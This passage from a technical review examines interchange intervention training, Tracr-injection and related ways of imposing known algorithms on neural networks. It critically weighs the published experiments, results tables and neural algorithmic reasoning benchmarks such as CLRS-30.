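If the IIT loss is zero, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. Only experiments can show whether training brings the loss close to zero on a realistic task, and whether the resulting network performs better on unfamiliar inputs. In the paper that introduced the method, Geiger and colleagues ran three experiments, on images, navigation and language. For each task, they wrote a causal model that solves it, chose which parts of the network should represent the model's variables, and tested the trained network on inputs that differ systematically from its training data.

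They also tried two other ways of using the same causal model. In multi-task training, they trained small linear classifiers to read the variables' values from the chosen parts of the network, and used the classifiers' errors to update both the classifiers and the network. In data augmentation, they swapped pieces of two inputs instead of activations, and used the causal model to compute the correct answer for the new input.

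### Pointers among handwritten digits

In MNIST pointer-value retrieval, each input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits, and the top-left digit is a pointer. The answer is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right if it is 7 to 9. The causal model has one variable for each digit's value and a rule that looks up the answer.

Geiger and colleagues used ResNet18, an image-recognition network built mainly from convolutions, which compute each unit from a small patch of the layer below. They divided one early layer into quadrants and assigned each quadrant to the digit in the same position in the image. The training grids never had a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 in the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 in the bottom right. Each digit was missing from one position but present in the others, and the test used the missing combinations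 of digit and position.

| Training method | Correct answers, training (%) | Correct answers, test (%) | Interchange intervention accuracy, training (%) | Interchange intervention accuracy, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT without typed swaps | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
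| IIT | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| IIT plus multi-task | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |

The last two rows use typed interventions. All four variables have the same type, a digit from 0 to 9, so the value of one can replace the value of another. Suppose the base grid has a 2 as its pointer and an 8 in the top right, and the source grid has a 3 in the bottom left. A typed swap can copy the source's bottom-left quadrant into the base's top-right quadrant, which changes the causal model's answer to 3. The upper layers of the network then receive a 3 in the top right, together with the correct answer. Swaps between matching positions can't do this because no training image has a 3 in the top right, which is presumably why accuracy drops to 0.09% without typing.

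In the same swap, the gradient trains the lower layers through both runs. In the base run, it passes through the three quadrants that were not replaced and trains these layers to encode the pointer. In the source run, it passes through the copied quadrant and trains them to encode a 3 at the bottom left in a form that the upper layers can use at the top right.

Data augmentation also puts a 3 in the top right, by moving the picture, and it raises test accuracy from 0% to 90.90%. So most of the improvement seems to come from exposing the network to the missing combinations, whether as pictures or as activations. IIT scores three percentage points higher than data augmentation, but the published figures for this task include no measure of variation between runs.

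I think the interchange intervention accuracy is also less impressive than it looks.

ResNet18 has applied only one convolution by this layer, so each quadrant holds little more than a filtered copy of the corresponding picture. Swapping quadrants there is almost the same as swapping pictures, which may be why augmentation reached 92% with no loss on the network's internal activations. The high score fits the label "value of the top-right digit", but it doesn't show that the network has worked out the value by that layer. When Geiger and colleagues aligned the variables with layers closer to the output, where the network is more likely to have identified the digits, the training was ineffective.

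### Commands in a grid world

ReaSCAN is a synthetic navigation task. The network receives a command, such as to walk to a yellow square, and a grid containing an agent and some objects. It has to produce the agent's actions. The causal model reads the size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object, computes the vertical and horizontal distances to it, and outputs the action sequence.

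The network used a convolutional part to process the grid and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to read the command and produce the actions. The vector that the command reader computes at the noun has 75 numbers, which the researchers divided into blocks of 25 for size, colour and shape. The action-producing part starts from a vector of 100 numbers, and they assigned half of it to each distance. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were exactly right, first without a swap and then after one, averaged over three runs.

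| Left out of training | Standard | Multi-task | IIT | IIT plus multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares | 56.0 / 44.3 | 76.9 / 68.4 | 74.1 / 70.6 | 80.4 / 70.7 |
| Small cylinders | 41.7 / 35.6 | 39.5 / 45.8 | 65.7 / 65.2 | 74.8 / 75.3 |
| Targets to the south-west | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 5.2 | 14.72 / 11.8 |
| Sequences of 11 to 13 actions | 5.7 / 0.3 | 9.1 / 0.2 | 10.2 / 4.8 | 25.82 / 8.5 |

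The combination gave the most correct sequences on every test. IIT alone clearly beat multi-task training only on small cylinders. It did slightly worse on yellow squares, and the difference on long sequences was much smaller than the variation between runs.

Even the best network failed on most south-west targets and most long sequences. A lack of suitable swaps may not fully explain this, because a swap can in principle combine a southward distance from one example with a westward distance from another, which would give the network activations that represent a south-west target. The network must still produce the right actions, which include three left turns because the agent starts facing east. The causal model treats the whole action sequence as a single output variable, so it has no intermediate steps that could guide the part of the network that produces the sequence.

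### Relations between sentences

The third task, MQNLI, is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The causal model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases, including their objects. In the example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread", and the model combines this relation with the rest of the two sentences to get the answer.

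Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer with 12 layers, on 500,000 examples. They assigned the variable to the vector above the first sentence's verb, and trained separate networks with this vector taken from layer 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. They paired each of 50,000 base examples with 20 sources, which they tried to choose so that half of the swaps would change the correct answer. From layer 6 onward, IIT brought both ordinary accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy to nearly 100%. Results were worse at earlier layers, probably because the vector above the verb did not yet contain enough information from the other words.

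Data augmentation, which swapped the verb phrases in the text, also gave perfect answers, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low. Of the three experiments, this one gives the best evidence that IIT changes the inside of a network, because the two methods performed equally well but had such different effects on the inside. However, the low score concerns only one vector per layer, so the test would miss the relation if BERT computed it above another word after augmentation. The safest conclusion is that IIT puts the variable where the researcher wants it, which is useful to anyone who later has to interpret the network.

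### Predicting a variable and using it

Multi-task training and IIT use the same variables and the same parts of the network. In multi-task training, a classifier's error falls as soon as those parts contain the information, even if later layers ignore it. The IIT loss instead depends on the network's output, so it falls only if the swapped value affects the answer correctly.

Typed swaps also supplied combinations that the classifiers never received, so the gap between 0% and 93.93% on the digit test doesn't measure this difference alone. IIT without typed swaps is a fairer comparison. It failed the test too, but on the training data it raised interchange intervention accuracy from 88.80% to 99.47%, while multi-task training raised it only to 89.35%. Making the digits easier to predict had almost no effect on how the network used them. On ReaSCAN's yellow squares, however, multi-task training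 alone raised the corresponding score from 44% to 68%, so a network may start to use information that it has been trained to make available.

A similar gap appears in networks not trained to follow a causal model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used *pyvene*, a software library that supports IIT, to look for representations of gender in the language model Pythia-6.9B as it completed sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". A linear classifier predicted the pronoun's gender perfectly from almost every layer and position, but swapping activations along a learned direction changed the pronoun in far fewer places.

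In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), Tang, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned language models to report one of their own internal values, such as the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary training, the reports correlated well with naturally occurring values. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron, reports on later layers were at chance level except near the end of the text, so the models must have been inferring the natural values from other information. Reports on early layers were more accurate, with correlations as high as 0.86.

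They then added training examples that replaced the value with a random one and asked for the new value. This fixed most of the problem without making reports on natural values worse, and it helped most on unfamiliar text such as Bengali. The method differs from IIT because the target is the replacement value and there is no reference algorithm, but it supports the same conclusion about training on replaced values.

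### Later uses of the method

No one seems to have independently replicated the three original experiments. Much of the follow-up work comes from overlapping groups of researchers, and it changes the task, the reference or the alignment map.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied typed swaps to spelling in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*. They gave each letter a block of 16 numbers in an early layer of T5-small, a model that reads pieces of words and has no direct access to letters. In one swap for the string-reversal task, the base is "abc" and the source is "def". The block for "d" replaces the block for "c", so the correct output changes from "cba" to "dba".

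The researchers used these blocks to handle word pieces that the model had not seen in training. They averaged the 16 numbers for each letter over training examples and wrote the averages into the network in place of the unfamiliar piece's encoding. Accuracy on unfamiliar pieces rose from 0.25% to 28.01% for reversing strings, and from 2.91% to 72.63% for unscrambling words. The ordinary T5 model didn't receive these averages at test time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. It does show that people can put an imposed variable to practical use once they know where it is. ByT5, which reads text character by character, still did better, with 99.09% and 74.71%. On tasks that also depended on meaning and context, IIT did better than the other fine-tuned models, but sometimes only by about one percentage point.

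In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024) used real images to fine-tune CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits an image. They wanted it to prefer descriptions, which can replace an image for a blind reader, over captions, which add information to it. Their causal structure contained only the distinction between these two kinds of text. They didn't choose in advance which directions in the network's activations represented this distinction, but learned them during fine-tuning.

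When they trained only small additions to CLIP's weights, the IIT version preferred the description about 87% of the time, compared with about 90% for the version trained on the preference alone. They report that IIT better preserved CLIP's other abilities, but the evidence is mixed. On the CIFAR-100 image set, the IIT version scored 53.7% and the other version 55.6%, a difference well within the variation over five runs.

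The change inside the network was clearer. The researchers computed how much each word affected the score through the learned directions and how much through other routes. With IIT, the effect through the learned directions correlated at 0.23 with human ratings of how easily a word evokes an image, and the effect through other routes at only 0.03. Without IIT, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.30, so the distinction between words that easily evoke an image and words that don't was not confined to the learned directions.

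Training the directions can itself create part of the effect that researchers then report. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examines this risk in distributed alignment search, which trains its map with the IIT objective. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the swapped output becomes more certain, so training rewards a larger effect than copying the source's entire state at the same point in the network would produce.

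Other work replaces the causal model with a second network. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, trained a small language model to respond to swapped activations as a larger one does, and it predicted text better than a model distilled in the standard way. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, trained a language model to explain the decisions of frozen classifiers that take both images and text. Adding an IIT loss and a penalty on differences in weights gave the best combined faithfulness score for ten of twelve classifier-dataset pairs. They added both terms at once and used a single random seed, so IIT's contribution is unclear. The large network or classifier is also no easier to understand than its imitator, so these results are more relevant to performance and fidelity than to legibility. At least one medical application,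 *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), uses an explicit causal model.

### Choosing the location and the causal model

IIT with a fixed map requires a good guess about where in the network to place each variable. The location must be late enough for the network to have computed the variable and early enough for it to use the result. The digit task needed an early layer with each quadrant directly above its picture, while the sentence task needed the middle of the network or later. Huang and colleagues recommend placing letters in early layers when the task depends on meaning, because the network has to identify the letters before it can recognise the word.

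For ReaSCAN, Geiger and colleagues report that the choice of map and the way they paired examples both substantially affected performance and generalisation. A poor result with IIT could therefore mean that the causal model doesn't suit the network, or only that the researcher chose the wrong map or the wrong pairs.

Swaps can also put a network into a state that no input produces, as happens in the AND network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes an additional loss to address this in a method that searches for alignments. The loss pulls the activations after a swap toward natural activations that encode the same variable values. IIT trains the network itself on these artificial states, so part of its training and part of its score depend on states that never occur without a swap.

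The causal model also has to be right, because otherwise the targets for some swaps would be wrong. The original experiments don't test what happens when it is wrong, since all three tasks are synthetic and their causal models give the correct answer to every input. Huang and colleagues warn that the trained network is likely to amplify any bias in the causal model.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) describes a system that isn't given a causal model. It disturbs its own components, observes the effects, and learns to predict the effects of disturbances it hasn't tried. In a small network with a known structure, it identified critical and redundant parts but didn't reliably find parts that work only in combination. Such predictions also may not correspond to concepts people understand, whereas IIT starts from variables a person has named.

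## Experiments that write a program into a transformer

A causal model specifies variables and rules, but the researcher still has to decide where to put them in the network. A RASP program also specifies which positions each layer uses and the value of every variable after each layer. Researchers have used both as training targets. In 2026, some of them stopped using the matching loss and instead wrote programs directly into the weights of pretrained models.

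### Supervising attention patterns

Weiss and colleagues tested whether a transformer can learn to carry out a given RASP program. They trained one network on each of three tasks: double-histogram, sorting, and listing the distinct tokens from most to least frequent. They multiplied the squared-error loss on the attention patterns by 100 because it is otherwise very small.

The sorting program takes two attention steps. In the first, each token attends to all smaller tokens, and the number of them is its rank. In "cab", the ranks of c, a and b are 2, 0 and 1. In the second step, each output position attends to the token whose rank matches that position, which gives "abc".

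A transformer trained only on correct answers tends to find a different method from the program's. Weiss and colleagues removed one of the two layers that the sorting program needs, and accuracy stayed at 99% or above. The one-layer networks spread their attention fairly evenly over the input. They seem to have counted how often each symbol occurs and worked out the sorted sequence from the counts, which is possible because the alphabet is finite. Across eight tasks, only one network trained on answers alone had attention patterns that fully matched the program's.

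| Task | Accuracy, answers only (%) | Accuracy, with attention supervision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Double-histogram | 99.58 | 99.9 |
| Sorting | 99.96 | 99.0 |
| Order of frequency | 95.99 | 99.9 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first gives the best of four networks after 100 passes through the training data and the second gives a single network after 250. The sorting networks also had alphabets of different sizes. The extra loss did little harm, but the improvement on the frequency task could come from longer training.

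Similar attention patterns rule out some methods. For example, a head that attends only to smaller tokens can't be spreading its attention evenly over the input. But it could still take any kind of information from those tokens.

RASP's way of counting repeated tokens shows the difference. The input starts with a marker, §, and each token attends equally to the marker and to all copies of itself. In "§aab", each "a" gives 1/3 of its attention to the marker and 1/3 to each "a". If the marker has value 1 and the letters have value 0, the head outputs 1/3, which the feed-forward layer can convert into 3 − 1 = 2, the number of a's. If every position has the same value, a head with the same attention pattern outputs that value regardless of the count, so the network would have to count somewhere else.

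The frequency network had room to do so because it had two heads in each of its three layers, while the program needs only one head in the second layer and one in the third. Weiss and colleagues left the other head in each of those two layers unsupervised. They also didn't overwrite any values to test what role those values played. These choices are reasonable for a study of whether transformers can reproduce a program's attention patterns, but they leave open whether these networks run the programs.

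### Tracr-injection step by step

Vergara-Browne and Soto matched the values of a program's variables, and did so in GPT-2-large, which had already learned to predict ordinary text. They wrote three RASP programs:

- **Shuffle-Dyck** checks that every kind of bracket balances, regardless of how the kinds overlap, so "[(])" is correct. Training strings had up to 30 brackets of three kinds.
- **Counting** reports the number of x's in a string of up to 40 x's and y's.
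- **Addition** adds two whole numbers. The numbers in training went up to 450.

The procedure is the same for each program:

1. Compile the program with Tracr into a small transformer with $k$ layers. Running it on a training example gives the value of every variable after each layer.
2. Project GPT-2's residual stream into the compiled model's smaller space with a linear map, which trains together with GPT-2.
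3. Match the two, layer by layer, with the cosine loss

$$L_{\text{ALG}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h^{i}_{\text{mapped}},\, h^{i}_{\text{compiled}}\big)\Big)$$

4. Preserve GPT-2's general abilities with a KL term, which penalises changes to its predicted probabilities on ordinary web text.
5. Shuffle whatever the linear map doesn't read. After layer $k$, split each activation vector into the part inside the projected subspace, $h_{\text{proj}}$, and the remainder, then replace the remainder with the one from another example in the batch:

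$$h' = h_{\text{proj}} + \mathrm{roll}\big(h - h_{\text{proj}}\big)$$

The shuffle gives the later layers the right variables for the current example mixed with unrelated information from another example, so they can get the answer reliably only from the variables. Without it, GPT-2 could encode the program's variables but compute the answer from something else.

After training, a reader can use the linear map to decode the variables at each token, which can't be seen by looking at the raw activations. On "[(])", the running balance of square brackets is 1, 1, 0, 0 and that of round brackets is 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither goes below zero and both end at zero, so the program's final variable is "true".

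The comparison model trained on the same examples with the task loss and the KL term, but without the matching loss or the shuffle.

| Task | Original GPT-2-large (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Tracr-injection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Addition | 0.1 | 99.7 | 95.0 |
| Counting | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Vergara-Browne and Soto expected ordinary fine-tuning to perform better than Tracr-injection because it has fewer requirements to satisfy. The difference was negligible on two tasks, but on addition the error rate was 5% with Tracr-injection and 0.3% with fine-tuning. General language ability hardly changed with either method. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 569.7 on a Shakespeare corpus before training and at most 572.4 after Tracr-injection. Accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage stayed within 0.1 points,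 though results on two classification tests moved by up to eight points, in both directions.

### Whether the algorithm was installed

Noise damaged performance more when added to the program's subspace than when added in random directions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Vergara-Browne and Soto ran the test only on Shuffle-Dyck and only at the last matched layer, where the subspace already contains the program's final answer. The shuffle had also trained the later layers to ignore everything outside the subspace. A network that computed the answer by a different method and then wrote it into the subspace would therefore produce the same result. Its intermediate variables could all be correct and still have no effect on the answer.

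Unfamiliar inputs are a better test, because a network that runs the program should succeed wherever the program does. Vergara-Browne and Soto tried nine kinds and worked out which ones the compiled program could handle.

| Task | Test | Can the compiled program do it? | Tracr-injection (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck | Correct string with the last bracket removed | Yes | 96.6 | 75.28 |
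| Shuffle-Dyck | Triple length | No | 98.5 | 88.6 |
| Shuffle-Dyck | A fourth kind of bracket | No | 99.1 | 84.3 |
| Addition | Carrying through every digit, as in 299 + 1 | Yes | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | No | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Addition | Decimals | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Counting | Strings of x's only | Yes | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| Counting | Every y replaced by z | Yes | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Counting | Triple length | No | 2.8 | 3.5 |

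The compiled program would solve four of these tests perfectly, but Tracr-injection comes close on only one of them. The most informative failure is on the test that replaces y with z. The counting program ignores every character except x, so this change wouldn't affect its output. The trained network gets only 4.6% right, so it isn't running the program on inputs like "x z x x z".

The network doesn't follow the program where it succeeds, either. On Shuffle-Dyck, it did well on strings too long for the compiled model and on brackets missing from the compiled model's vocabulary. Training toward the program seems to have steered GPT-2 to a more general way of checking brackets, which is useful, but the program alone can't account for it. The Shuffle-Dyck tests are also more forgiving, because they require only a yes or no, while the other tasks require an exact number. In the test with a missing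 bracket, the right answer is always "no", so a network that leaned toward "no" would score well. Each result comes from a single random seed, so small differences in the table mean little. There are only 40 strings of x's, so the gap there is about four or five strings.

My best reading, if the table is taken at face value, would be too generous to call any of the three programs fully installed.

 

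Training did teach the network to compute the program's variables for inputs like those in training. The cosine loss measures whether the values after each layer are correct, so any computation that produces those values on the training examples satisfies it. Trace supervision in ALTA has the same weakness, and the networks there failed on longer strings even with attention weights taken from the compiler. If a network learns to count with a separate rule for each total, it also sees few examples of totals near 40, because a random string of up to 40 x's and y's rarely contains that many x's.

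Decoding the variables on failed inputs would help locate the fault. If the decoded count is wrong, the early layers haven't learned the program's rules. If it is right, the later layers are using it incorrectly. Vergara-Browne and Soto suspect that the network stops representing the variables on very unfamiliar inputs. They suggest training on the program's causal structure, as IIT does, and note that some RASP programs may be inherently harder for transformers to learn.

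### Installing letters with typed swaps

Huang and colleagues did train on causal structure, but their reference algorithms specify much less. For every task, the causal model identifies the letters of the input and then computes the answer from them. For reversal, it prints the letters backwards, and for unscrambling, it finds a word in a dictionary. Only the letters have an assigned place in the network. T5-small, which has 60 million parameters, represents each word piece as 512 numbers. The blocks for up to 16 letters take up half of these numbers, and the rest are free for everything else.

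The task loss and the swap loss had equal weight. Each swap needs a correct answer for the altered string, which is easy to compute for reversal. For tasks that depend on a dictionary, the researchers kept only swaps that produced a string already in their dataset, and used that string's answer.

On unfamiliar word pieces, the IIT-trained model used averaged letter codes at test time. The results below don't involve those codes, so they give a better idea of the effect of the training itself. "T5 with letters" is the same model with its input split into single characters.

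| Task | T5 (%) | T5 with IIT (%) | T5 with letters (%) | ByT5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 49.29 | 59.72 | 53.42 | 99.22 |
| Converting units by moving the decimal point | 86.84 | 95.02 | 94.07 | 99.68 |
| Unscrambling a word | 97.80 | 98.97 | 99.46 | 99.19 |
| Correcting a single word | 69.29 | 77.02 | 78.54 | 76.14 |
| Correcting a word when the right correction depends on context | 36.59 | 46.55 | 45.26 | 33.66 |
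| Word search, hardest version | 64.13 | 64.82 | 51.11 | 57.52 |

In word search, the model gets a clue and 24 letters, and has to find a matching word written backwards. For the clue "color" and the letters "augustmacaronihsilgneerg", the answer is "green". The hardest version rewords the clues and lets the hidden words overlap.

IIT improved on ordinary T5 in every row, by between 0.7 and 10.4 points. Some of the improvement may come from extra data, since there were five to ten times as many swaps as original training examples, and training took 2.5 times as long. Huang and colleagues didn't include a data-augmentation control like the one in the original IIT experiments. Splitting the input into letters, a much simpler change, did about as well on four of the six tasks.

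The gain in legibility is easier to see. When the researchers plotted the 16-number codes in two dimensions, codes for the same letter clustered together wherever the letter appeared in the word. Vowels were separate from consonants, with "y" mostly in between, although the causal model doesn't distinguish them. The same locations in ordinary T5 showed no clusters like these. The plot shows only that the letters can be decoded from the codes. The averaged codes also give some causal evidence, because writing them into the network let it unscramble most words made of unfamiliar pieces.

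### Writing the weights directly

A compiler can also add a program to a pretrained model without any training. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added a calculator to IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B this way. The calculator adds, subtracts and multiplies numbers of up to six digits. Both models have a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, and Sah appended 1,140 new ones to Granite and 2,555 to Qwen. The calculator works in the new dimensions, which the models' original weights don't read, and affects the text by raising the scores of the correct digits at the output.

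Modern language models make this harder than it was for Tracr, because they rescale the whole residual vector before each layer by a factor that varies from token to token. A stored 7 might reach the next layer as 0.7 or 14. Sah's circuits therefore store a reference value next to each variable. Rescaling multiplies both by the same factor λ, so their ratio stays the same:

$$\frac{\lambda x}{\lambda r_0} = \frac{x}{r_0}$$

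On unseen problems, Granite's accuracy rose from 24.7% to 96.7% and Qwen's from 73.7% to 99.7%. Fine-tuning small additions to the weights on 12,800 examples gave only 42.2% and 61.7%. The calculator gave no answer on any of the 10,534 texts that Sah chose because they contained nothing it should answer. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Granite went from 73.16% to 74.15% and Qwen from 75.59% to 76.35%, so adding the calculator did no apparent damage.

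Two of Sah's failed variants help explain what a host needs. The first cleared space for the calculator inside Granite's existing dimensions without retraining. This preserved the arithmetic but ruined the language model, raising its perplexity from 14.3 to 1,743. Tracr-injection avoids this by letting the host adapt during training. In the second variant, the calculator wrote its answers to Granite one digit at a time, although Granite normally reads numbers in chunks of up to three digits. On 60 GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 68.33% to 36.67%. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, the calculator's results were exact, but Granite misread or mishandled them.

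Since Sah specified every step of the calculator, it is about as easy to understand as a component can be. But its non-zero weights make up less than 0.06% of either model, and the rest is no easier to understand than before. The calculator also does not handle chains of operations, decimals or numbers of seven or more digits, so the host model answers these by its own unknown method.

An exact copy of a network is no easier to understand than the original. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small story-writing network into 40 layers added to Qwen3.5-0.8B. In the runs they tested, the compiled network produced the same characters as the standalone version. But the original is a trained network with 5.7 million non-zero weights, and matching its output doesn't explain how it writes stories. They also describe Qwenputer, an earlier project that compiled a processor into layers added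 to Qwen3.5-4B. That processor can run ordinary programs, whose steps a person can follow.

Programmers can also write one part of a network and train the rest. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) presents Cajal, a small language that compiles programs that operate on true and false values into neurons through which gradients can flow. In one task, a network has to return an image of a handwritten 1 unchanged and turn any other digit into a 1. The researchers wrote the "if … then … else" in Cajal and trained the network to recognise a 1 and to draw one. It learned faster and from less data than a network without the written part, and the researchers also found it easier to debug.

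But further training can destroy a written program. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), language models received the rules of unpublished games and wrote the weights of networks to play them. These weights generalised better than weights the same networks learned from example levels. However, one network lost most of its success after a single update with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. A penalty for moving away from the initial weights, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, might prevent this, but it would limit what the network can learn.

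### The largest models so far

GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, appears to be the largest pretrained model trained to match a compiled program. Among models that had programs written directly into their weights, the largest clear success is Qwen 3.5 4B, with 4.2 billion parameters. Sah also put simple logic circuits into Google's Gemma 4 E4B. The circuits worked in all 64 test cases once they were confined to the first 19 layers.

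Researchers have applied related methods to other pretrained models, including one larger than those above, but without training them to follow an algorithm. Tang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B to report their own internal values. *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (2025) trains a linear encoder to translate LLaMA 3.1 8B's activations into symbols for the two numbers and the operation in an arithmetic problem. The encoder's loss compares its output with the correct symbols, so a low loss shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations.

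## Benchmarks that supervise every step of a classical algorithm

Textbook algorithms make convenient reference algorithms because anyone can run one, record its state after each step, and train a network to reproduce those states as well as the final answer. Researchers call this field neural algorithmic reasoning, after *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021), a DeepMind article that describes it as building neural networks that can execute algorithms. The article's aim is for such networks to run classical algorithms on inputs the originals can't handle. Work in the field also tests, on a large scale, whether a loss on every intermediate step makes a network follow those steps.

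### Thirty algorithms and their hints

The main benchmark is CLRS-30, named after the initials of Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2022) starts from 94 algorithms and data structures in the book and keeps 30 algorithms, which cover sorting, searching, graphs, strings, geometry and dynamic programming. It leaves out problems with no known efficient solution, tasks with numerical answers, and algorithms that need extra memory as they run.

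Every input is a graph. For sorting, each item is a node that carries its value and its position. The answer is a set of pointers, in which each item points to the one before it in sorted order and the smallest item points to itself.

Insertion sort, for example, goes through a list from left to right and moves each item into its place among the items before it. On the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 the order changes like this:

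$$5\,2\,4\,3\,1 \;\to\; 2\,5\,4\,3\,1 \;\to\; 2\,4\,5\,3\,1 \;\to\; 2\,3\,4\,5\,1 \;\to\; 1\,2\,3\,4\,5$$

After each insertion, the benchmark's hints record the current pointers, how far the algorithm has got, and the slot where the latest item went. After the first insertion, 5 points to 2 and 2 points to itself. Bubble sort and heapsort end with the same pointers as insertion sort, so only the hints distinguish the three algorithms in training.

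The standard network has three parts, which repeat with the same weights at every step:

1. An encoder turns each node's inputs and current hints into a vector.
2. A processor, usually a graph neural network, updates each vector using messages from other nodes.
3. A decoder reads the next hints from the updated vectors, and these predictions go back into the encoder.

After the last step, another decoder reads the answer from the vectors. In training, the true hints replace the predicted ones about half the time, which keeps an early mistake from spoiling the rest of the run. The loss adds the error on the answer to the error on the hints at every step $t$:

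$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \sum_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}$$

This is the two-part loss with λ = 1, and the sum over hints is the matching loss.

Networks are trained on inputs with 16 nodes and tested on inputs with 64. The score is roughly the percentage of individual pointers or labels that the network predicts correctly. In the original experiments, a processor that let every node send messages to every other node scored above 90% on most tasks at the training size, but averaged 44.99% on the larger inputs, where the best of the five processors averaged 50.84%.

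### Do hints help?

Veličković and colleagues considered hints fundamental to progress, but results from the next two years suggested otherwise. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022), Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues trained three of the benchmark's processors with and without hints and compared their average scores on the larger inputs.

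| Processor | With hints (%) | Without hints (%) | Tasks on which no hints did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between all nodes | 51.02 | 60.04 | 22 of 30 |
| Messages only along links in the input or hints | 52.31 | 57.02 | 20 of 30 |
| Attention | 44.69 | 49.53 | 16 of 30 |

In principle, hints should supply information that the answers lack. On a graph without loops, for instance, breadth-first search (which visits nodes in order of their distance from the start) and depth-first search (which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up) give the same pointers, so the answers don't show which one was used. Scores with hints were still low, partly because of how the benchmark encodes positions, which is unrelated to hints. It spaces positions evenly between 0 and 1, so they are closer together in larger graphs. A network that performed depth-first search perfectly on 16 nodes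 failed on the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, whose positions all lie between 0 and 0.25.

The comparison may even have been unfair to training without hints. In the standard design, predicted hints pass through a decoder and an encoder at every step, so switching hints off also removes some computation. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, restored that computation without training it to match any targets. They also withheld position information when the answer doesn't depend on it. Their networks beat the standard hint-trained ones on 14 of 18 tasks. For sorting, they added a loss that pulls together the internal vectors for lists with the same relative order. This network scored 98.74%, while the standard hint-trained networks scored between 32% and 80%, depending on which sorting algorithm the hints came from.

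The same experiments provide the best early evidence that hints can help. Hint-ReLIC, an earlier method, uses hints to identify which parts of an input can't affect the current step, and trains the network to ignore them. It beat both of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's versions on 10 of the 17 tasks they compared. On the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest path between every pair of nodes, it scored 72.23%, compared with 42.16% for the network without hints. So the hints did contain useful information, but a plain prediction loss was a poor way to teach it to the network.

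*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) improves on these scores, reporting an average of 96.64%. Its network keeps a vector for every pair of nodes and updates it through each possible third node, a pattern taken from Floyd–Warshall. Ten of its 30 scores come from runs with hints. Without any hints it averages 94.81%, so hints added about 5.5 points on average across those ten tasks. On most of the other tasks the network did better without hints, and the versions without hints also generally performed better on inputs of up to 256 nodes.

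In November 2026, *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) scored higher than FloydNet without using hints. A related design, trained separately for each task, averaged 97.04%, and a single network for all 30 tasks averaged 97.20%. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026), which trains the encoder to preserve the algorithm's current state, reports a lower score of 88.41%.

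Hints have done little for transformers that read algorithms as text, either. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) added a loss on exact intermediate states to transformers that predict where the holes will be in a sheet that has been folded, punched and unfolded. They trained on one to four folds and tested on five to eight. With a position encoding based on relative distances, accuracy was 65.1% without the extra loss and 66.7% with it. With ordinary position encodings, it was 2.1% without the loss and 2.6% with it. The benefit reached 8.2 points in their largest model, so it may grow with size. On a text version of eight CLRS algorithms, the loss and the relative encoding together raised accuracy at the training size from 16.8% to 20.7%, but no version exceeded 0.3% at 64 nodes.

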